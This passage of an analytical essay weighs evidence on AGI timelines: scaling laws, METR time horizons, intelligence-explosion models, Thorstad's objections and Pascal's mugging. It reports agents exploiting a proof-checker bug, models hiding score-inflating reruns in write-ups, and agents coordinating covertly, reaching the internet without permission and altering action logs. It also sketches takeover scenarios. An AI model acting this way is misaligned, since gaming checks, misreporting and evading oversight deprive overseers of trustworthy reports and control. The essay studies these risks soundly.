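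Their advice on how to spend the computing power was wrong, however. They recommended putting most of any increase into larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the size of the model and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It outperformed the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, which had used the same computing power, because it had learned from more than four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues also added a floor to the formula:

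*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of text, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the error that remains however large *N* and *D* become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. As a model's error approaches *E*, additional computing power reduces it less and less.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports errors of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte on private code for four models, each using roughly ten times as much computing power as the one before. The first two steps cut the error by 10 and 9 percent, close to Kaplan's rule, but the third cut it by only 4 percent. Gains on research papers and mathematics problems also shrank by more than half at that step. Four models are too few to show whether the method is nearing a floor or the largest run went less well.

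OpenAI's models show no sign of a plateau. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, published the errors of its models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that this error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomes the figures as rare confirmation from inside a closed company. However, the faster rate was measured over less than a year and only on code, which AI companies have worked especially hard on.

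Lower loss also doesn't show which abilities will appear, because loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, most of them easy, while a long task may depend on a few hard ones. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes the task about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it does so about 90 percent of the time. A small improvement in the average could therefore produce a large jump on one task and none on another.

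Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. In this second stage, models practise tasks such as writing code and receive rewards for success. Scaling laws are good evidence that more computing power will keep improving prediction, but they don't establish whether better prediction and more practice will lead to AGI.

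### How fast effective compute is growing

Scaling laws matter for AGI only if effective compute keeps growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about 11-fold a year, based on records of very different lengths. Computing power per dollar has grown steadily for six decades, but spending on hardware has grown at its present rate for only one decade. For algorithms, they cite a fall of about two-thirds a year in the computing power needed to match AlexNet, the program that transformed image recognition in 2012. Under Kaplan's rule, 11-fold annual growth would cut prediction error by about 11 percent a year and halve it in under six years.

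The figure for algorithms is the least certain. Genewein and colleagues mention another estimate of sixfold a year, which would raise the total to more than 22-fold. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) implies a lower figure. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of public training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and better models had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, they total 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, and effective compute would grow only sevenfold a year.

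Patel and Han tested fairly easy skills and could not use the companies' private methods, so their figure may be too low for the leading companies. Magic, for example, says it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the computing power. But even sevenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by nearly 17,000 in five years.

### METR's time horizons

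METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability more directly by asking how long a task AI can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise a set of mostly software tasks and timed them. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

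where *t* is the time a person needs for the task and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50 percent time horizon. The hours are human hours. An AI with a five-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes.

The longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and was about an hour in March 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

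These results allow a rough test of extrapolation. When the best horizon was about five hours, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* calculated that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because progress seemed to have sped up, its own guess was 24 hours, with 15 and 40 as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The tasks have changed since, but 27 hours is close to that guess and well above the old trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

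The 27-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the trend. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could have made the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

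Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was easier than it looked, but difficulty rose steadily outside the 2-to-30-minute range, so this does not account for the later growth.

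Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. Exponential growth in hours does not have to mean exponential growth in ability, and "hitting a wall" is equally hard to define. This weakens abstract claims about the speed of progress, but someone who wants to know whether AI can do a week of a programmer's work can still use the hours.

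Longer tasks also make the measurement expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. As AI approaches human level, evaluators may find it harder to tell how close it is.

### Proofs that nobody had found

Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results from 2026 that tested what AI can do when no person knows the answer. AI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids pushed by an outside force, can become infinite in a finite time. AI also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. That proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

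These results go well beyond the Olympiad gold medal that surprised the tournament's forecasters in 2025, because these problems, unlike Olympiad problems, had no known solutions. Hattiangadi and colleagues asked how machines could discover what people do not know how to do, and machines can now do this at least in mathematics.

The proofs refute the general claim that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They leave open whether AI could make the kind of breakthrough Hattiangadi and colleagues had in mind, a conceptual one in building intelligence. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, which it can't do for most discoveries, and people had already stated these problems precisely and decided they were worth solving. Nobody has a precise statement of the breakthrough in building intelligence or a quick test for it.

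### Text, money and electricity

Several of the trends behind these results cannot continue indefinitely, and human-written text may run short first. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and projects that developers will use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

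Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power of the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. Under Hoffmann's rule, developers should split that growth equally, doubling both the size of the model and the amount of training text each year. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The whole stock of text is 20 times that, so a little over four doublings would use it up in 2028.

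Developers can delay the shortage by reusing text or by selecting better text, which Patel and Han found more valuable than improving the models. They can also have AI generate its own training material by practising in simulations or in the real world, which Genewein and colleagues think may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly. That works best for code and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt and discard the failures. For legal advice or scientific judgement, someone still has to decide which of the generated text is good.

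Money sets a firmer limit. If a company spends $1 billion on a training run and increases that 2.5-fold every year, a run will cost about $100 billion after five years and about $9.5 trillion after ten, a sizable fraction of the world's annual output. Spending growth must therefore slow within a decade or so unless AI transforms the economy first.

If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year. Under Kaplan's rule, prediction error would fall by about 7 percent a year instead of 11. The slowdown would probably be larger than that, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Progress toward AGI would slow but not necessarily stop.

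Electricity is unlikely to stop AI training runs from growing before 2030. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues examined limits on power, chips and data, and the delays inside large computers. They concluded that by 2030 a company could probably carry out a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. They expected power and chip manufacturing to be the tightest constraints. Such a run would need several gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. They studied whether the run was feasible, and investors might still decide that it was not worth the price.

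Genewein and colleagues think growth might continue without major obstacles until 2030 and multiply effective compute by another thousand, but they consider it equally possible that present methods will reach their natural limits by then. Someone who calls AGI likely within a few years is assuming that growth will continue. Predicting AGI within several decades is safer, because there is more time for new methods to replace exhausted ones.

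### Work that is hard to check

The best reason to doubt that current trends lead to AGI is that AI has improved most where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. It warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is weak or slow to arrive when the task is choosing a promising research direction.

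METR's November update included some tasks of this sort. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's staff to score. The staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do report improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But METR has no long trend line for these abilities like the one for software, and AGI would need both kinds of ability.

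Results inside AI companies are also less impressive than benchmark scores. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours and failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's trained models. The 46 percent success rate implies a 50 percent horizon of about two to four hours in OpenAI's real work, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. The comparison is loose because the models and timing methods differ.

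*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap at 80 percent reliability. Naam used each model's score on an index of many benchmarks to predict its METR horizon. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google measured. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

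One objection to Naam's comparison is that some real tasks are impossible. If a quarter of the requests in a company's records were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 80 percent. The tenfold gap at 50 percent reliability is probably a better guide. If that gap stayed constant, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by a little over three doublings, or about a year at the present rate. Naam believes the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. A gap that kept widening could delay AGI by many years. Four months of data from one company are not enough to settle whether it is widening, but further reports from OpenAI and Google could be.

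Some large projects using AI have already succeeded outside benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues cite the use of AI to translate Bun, a software project with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The task was huge, but it suited AI well because programmers could run the old and new versions and compare the results.

### What researchers expected

Many AI researchers have doubted that scaling would be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a panel report published in March 2025. Of the respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

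The question excluded new methods, so the answers do not show that 76 percent considered AGI unlikely. A researcher who expected AGI by 2035 through a new way of learning would have given the same answer as one who never expected it. "Current approaches" is also vague. Some respondents may have thought only of larger models and more text, whereas scaling to AGI, as used here, includes better algorithms, and Shah and colleagues' broadly interpreted paradigm includes still more.

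The survey is still evidence against being very confident. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, forecasters can't use trends in computing power to predict when someone will have it. MIRI's researchers could accept this and still expect AGI soon because so many people are looking for such ideas, but their forecast would then depend on someone finding one.

A larger survey from 2023, the one Bengio cited, asked about AI built by any method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that the aggregate forecast of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so neither date deserves much trust. Both surveys also predate the 2026 proofs and the growth of METR's horizons from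 about an hour to more than a day of human work, which might have changed some minds in either direction.

### What is observed and what is extrapolated

Researchers have observed that prediction error falls as effective compute grows, that AI can complete some software tasks that take people more than 20 hours, and that AI has proved theorems that mathematicians could not. These findings, which don't depend on a forecast, rule out the view that AI progress has already stopped and make it hard to argue that AGI is as remote as it seemed in 2022.

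Any forecast from this trend is an extrapolation and depends heavily on the doubling time. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times METR's highest figure, or a little more than six doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach a one-year horizon around September 2028. At the older rate of seven months, it would do so in the middle of 2030. It would take longer if training text or money ran short before then.

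A one-year horizon on checkable software tasks would not be enough for AGI. An AI could reach it and still be poor at choosing research questions, learning an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience, or noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. The step from checkable tasks to nearly all cognitive work has the least evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue, even though its agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

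Scaling to AGI is therefore a serious forecast, but it leaves open the important question of whether skill at checkable work will spread to other work. Someone who expects it to spread can reasonably call AGI likely within a decade or two, while someone who doesn't can reasonably put the chance much lower. Putting it close to zero would take far more evidence than today's gap between the two kinds of work. Even a 10 percent chance is high enough to justify research and monitoring by ordinary expected-value reasoning. The case for costly restrictions depends more on what AGI would do once it existed, including whether it would stay near human level.

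## Would AGI scale beyond human level?

The claim that AI would go far beyond human level is more speculative than the claim that it will reach that level. Nobody has built an AGI, so there is no record of growth past that point to extrapolate. Still, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least if groups of AI systems count as well as single ones. Engineers can run a program faster, give it more memory, pause it, and copy it along with everything it has learned, none of which they can do to a person. This advantage grows as computers improve.

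Theory sets no ceiling at human level either, though it provides no practical way to exceed that level. One formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, defines an agent's intelligence as its average performance over every task a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. An idealised agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it more closely with more computing power. Brute-force approximations need so much of it for each small gain that they aren't useful.

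### Four routes past human level

The most familiar route beyond human level is to keep adding computing power, larger models and more data. If thinking is a kind of search through possible explanations and plans, more computing power allows more search. But a chess program that tried every line of play would become impossibly slow long before it played well, so good ones rely on built-in or learned assumptions about which moves to consider. These can also limit what a system finds, and then more computing power doesn't help until someone improves the assumptions. Genewein and colleagues report that performance also plateaus fairly quickly when today's models are given more time to think about a problem.

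New methods could lift these caps. Researchers are trying to build models that keep learning after training, remember without limit and make reliable decisions. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that AGI will need additions like these. More radical changes, such as chips modelled on neurons, might follow if those efforts stall, but nobody can forecast when they would come or how much they would help.

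Large groups of AGI systems might achieve what no single system could, as companies and research institutes achieve what no one person could. Someone could design such a group, or it could grow out of a market in which AI systems trade services.

The last route is self-improvement. AI could write better AI software and design better chips. It could also produce better training data, much as the program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games against itself. Progress on any of these routes helps the others, because a better method reduces the computing power each copy needs, and more copies can look for better methods.

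### Why more copies could be enough

Running more copies of a program doesn't make any one copy more intelligent. If the first copy can't find the idea a proof needs, a million copies probably can't either, unless chance or different instructions lead one of them to a new approach. But organisations can do things that no member could do alone, because their members work at the same time and know different things.

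Human organisations lose much of this benefit to slow communication, which is why large ones need layers of managers. AI organisations might lose less. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee. One copy of an AGI could pass on what it had learned without years of teaching, and a company could start thousands more copies within hours.

The number of copies could also grow quickly: Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of about 25-fold a year. At that rate, an owner with only enough computing power to run 1,000 copies of the first AGI could run more than 15 million three years later. Copies would get cheaper even if the best models stopped improving. On present trends, the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

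Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. That conclusion is a little premature, because identical copies may share the same blind spots and nobody yet knows how much an AI group gains from size. A large group is well suited to a task that divides into thousands of separate parts, such as testing candidate drugs in simulation, but only speed helps when every step depends on the one before. To count as superintelligence, the systems would also have to beat large groups of experts at work that can't be divided.

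### What could slow each route

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions. They regard the size of each as an open question, since each has a possible remedy.

| Friction | Routes it would mainly slow |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs short | More computing power, models and data |
| Money, energy, chips or other resources run short | More computing power, models and data; groups; self-improvement |
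| Neural networks trained in today's way prove insufficient | More computing power, models and data |
| Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out | New methods; self-improvement |
| AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones (the "abstraction barrier") | More computing power, models and data; self-improvement |
| Nobody can measure general ability above human level well or quickly enough (the "evaluation problem") | More computing power, models and data; self-improvement |
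| Governments or the public deliberately slow AI down | All four |

Some obstacles apply to only one route beyond human level. The advantages of a new method may appear only at a scale that nobody will fund in advance, and larger groups of AI systems need more coordination. Self-improving AI would still have to wait for experiments, training runs and chip factories.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the abstraction barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity. They are probably right, but no single person of that period could have done so either. It took many people several centuries. The example is therefore better evidence that one model can't match the work of a whole civilisation than that it is less capable than a person. Even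 if the barrier is real, groups of human-level systems might get past it, as groups of people did.

The evaluation problem has already appeared in practice. In a study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The cheating occurred even in mathematics, where checking is easiest. A self-improvement process that relied on a faulty test could produce systems that were better at passing the test without having improved at research.

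### When self-improvement would accelerate

Self-improvement could be much more sudden than the other routes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software improvements because a company can use a better program almost at once, whereas better chips can take years to reach a data centre. Some AI research and development is already automated. Anthropic reports that the share AI does with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

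Full automation would create a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and Chan and colleagues estimate that a model would use about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

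A workforce of that size would speed things up at first, but progress might then slow as ideas became harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a standard economic model of innovation to work out which effect would win. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ measures the benefit of extra labour. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If labour stays the same, each doubling of software quality divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

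While people do the research, better software does not add to their number. After full automation, the researchers are software themselves. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many researchers, then *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β. The returns to research effort, *r*, are defined as λ/β, so progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* equals 1, the two effects cancel and software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

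Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace for the efficiency of training. Nine doublings would take

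4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. This assumes that *r* stays the same and nothing else holds progress back.

### How far to trust the 17 months

The estimates of *r* are weak. Their 90 percent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow. For example, if λ were 1 and β were 1.25, *r* would be 0.8 and the ninth doubling would take 18 months, compared with about two weeks on the central estimate. Ho and Whitfill themselves warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and they call for experiments.

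The average λ of 1.40 is also surprising, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than 2.6 times as fast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and are hard to coordinate. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed at its average of about 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, which is a fairly small difference. A mistake about *r* would matter much more.

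Ho and Whitfill's data also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains they credit to research may have come from hardware, which would make their estimate of *r* too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which could make them too low.

Progress could stall even if *r* is well above 1, because research needs more than labour. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would hold it back. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion. But small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones, and better ways to make these predictions would ease the shortage. Training data is less of a problem for AI research than for biology, because an AI can change a program and test it immediately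 but has to wait for cells to grow. Some tasks may also be hard to automate. In a theoretical model, such tasks need not prevent an explosion if the rest of the work is automated fast enough, but nobody knows which tasks will be hard to automate.

Training time is harder to reconcile with the 17-month figure. A large training run can take three months or more, but software quality would have to double every two weeks towards the end of the 17 months. AI would need to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or make training far quicker. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either approach can achieve.

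Ord works out how such delays change the mathematics. If λ is greater than β, the growth equation reaches infinity on a definite date, because it treats improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in steps, and Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date, so ability stays finite.

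Growth can still be extremely fast when each generation takes a minimum time. Suppose ability starts at 2 and is squared every three months. It would rise to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. A minimum generation time rules out infinite ability in a finite time, which hardly anyone expects, but not an explosion that people would be unable to manage.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the idea that growth would keep accelerating for long, and specifically the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argues that a claim so far outside ordinary experience needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't enough. For example, a well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to an infinite population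 by 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also argues that growth would slow because good ideas become harder to find and physical limits get in the way. For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and the plants that make them cost billions of dollars.

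Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the rest cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

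These objections weaken some older arguments. Chalmers proposed that as intelligence increases, the ability to design intelligent systems increases at least proportionately, and supported this by comparing what Turing designed with what an average person could. Thorstad answers that one example from the start of computing, when easy ideas remained, is no evidence about the hundredth round of self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad's paper and agree that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption.

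More recent work answers Thorstad better, though it does not reply to him point by point. Chan and colleagues' model includes a parameter, β, for ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad is right that this difficulty lies in the research problems and would affect artificial researchers too, but whether progress slows also depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Research on computer chips became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace by spending and hiring far more. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the number of artificial researchers could grow eighteenfold in little more than a year.

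Bottlenecks would limit an intelligence explosion but not prevent one. Progress at ten times the present rate would still compress years into months. The comparison with chess ratings is also weaker than it looks, because those ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially therefore depends heavily on the scale used to measure it.

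AI might get far beyond human level before physical limits stopped its growth. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. The objections are strongest against a superintelligence as far above people as people are above mice. They give much less reason to think AI would stop at the level of a good human researcher.

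### Can AI do AI research yet?

All these models describe what would happen after full automation. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested how close AI is to that point. They asked two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither had seen the paper describing that method, and neither could use the internet. Each had 3,000 hours on the processors used to train AI, and had to come up with ideas, run experiments and write up the results.

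Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training times it achieved 15 percent. It also seems to have borrowed from existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they obscured this in their write-ups. Their reasoning records show that they recognised the reruns would inflate the scores.

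Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training, which should have made the task much easier. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea even when they did not have to come up with it.

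An important limitation is that the test compares the models with a single successful paper, which most human teams given the same time and equipment would probably not have matched either. A fairer comparison would include abandoned projects. But the result is consistent with other evidence. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most evaluations of AI research cover narrow tasks with easily checked answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the newest, tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

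### 2027 or 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, expects these shortcomings to disappear soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Such an AI would be so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give it up. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

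The two dates are for different milestones, and automating AI research is a smaller job than automating everything. Even so, the gap is mainly a disagreement about whether AI's speed-up of some research work will soon extend to all of it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* lists the beliefs behind forecasts of early automation, including that much of AI research is essentially software engineering. The AI Futures Project's preferred forecasting method relies on a similar belief. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how quickly AI's boost to programmers is growing and extends the trend until AI can take over the coding. A date like Erdil's makes more sense if the remaining work is slow to automate, or if experiments and computing power hold back progress after coding is automated.

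The main new evidence behind the 2027 forecast is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That implies AI has made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. By Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic, AI could do this by eliminating about two-fifths of the time that research takes and leaving the rest unchanged, while a tenfold speed-up would require eliminating nine-tenths. The current figure is therefore compatible with either date.

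It is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. In August even Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecast moved this far in three months largely because of one estimate for one company, so it could easily move back. Repeating Owen and Bye's test with newer papers would be a useful check, because a model that regularly matched human discoveries could do much of the work that METR's time horizons leave out.

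### How far beyond human level would be dangerous?

AI may not need to be far above human level to threaten humanity's survival. The threat depends on its advantage over the people and other AI systems trying to stop it, and numbers and speed can provide an advantage even without superhuman intelligence. The 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would only be as good as top human researchers, but a leading AI company employs only a few thousand human ones.

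The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows that AI agents can coordinate without being superintelligent. Around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, each meant to work separately, used a makeshift message board to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission and tried to alter the records of their actions. Breaking into a company falls far short of defeating humanity. But copies of an AI with the same unwanted goal might cooperate more readily than people do, and millions of them could pursue it at once.

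In some fields, attackers also need less ability than defenders. An engineered virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally and still leave defenders behind. A group of human-level systems with expert knowledge of biology could exploit this advantage without being better than people at everything else.

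But human-level AI would have serious weaknesses. It would depend on data centres, electricity and chips that people supply, so people might be able to shut it down. They could also use other copies of the AI to look for attacks and repair the damage. Killing every person, or ending human control for good, is far harder than causing a disaster, and a group of AIs no cleverer than its opponents would probably make mistakes. A superintelligence might anticipate those countermeasures, so the danger would be greater if AI went far beyond human level.

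Even if all of Thorstad's objections are correct, they make an existential catastrophe less likely, not impossible. They are strongest against scenarios in which a single system becomes overwhelmingly powerful within months, and much weaker against scenarios in which companies run millions of human-level systems, come to depend on them, and discover too late that they cannot control them.

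## How much weight should a small or unknown probability carry?

The probability of extinction from AGI might be 10 percent, one in ten thousand or much lower. Critics of expected-value reasoning object that it will always favour precaution, however small the probability, because extinction is such a great loss. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

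The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God. If God exists, believers gain an eternity of happiness, and if not, they lose only some time and a few pleasures. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value, so belief is the better bet even if God almost certainly does not exist. A common objection is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might reward only atheists, which would give atheism an infinite expected value too.

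The same trouble can arise without infinity. In a short dialogue, Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun. The mugger claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal for his wallet, promising him extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is

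1,000 quadrillion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days.

He hands over the wallet. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger could simply have promised more.

Pascal has a better reply earlier in the dialogue. When the mugger offers 20,000 livres for the wallet, Pascal answers that so large a payment is much less believable than one of 100 livres. If the probability of payment always fell at least as fast as the promised sum grew, a bigger promise would never help the mugger. But it is hard to show that the probability always falls that fast. The many-gods objection also applies, since some other stranger might reward Pascal just as richly for keeping his wallet.

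### The case for fanaticism

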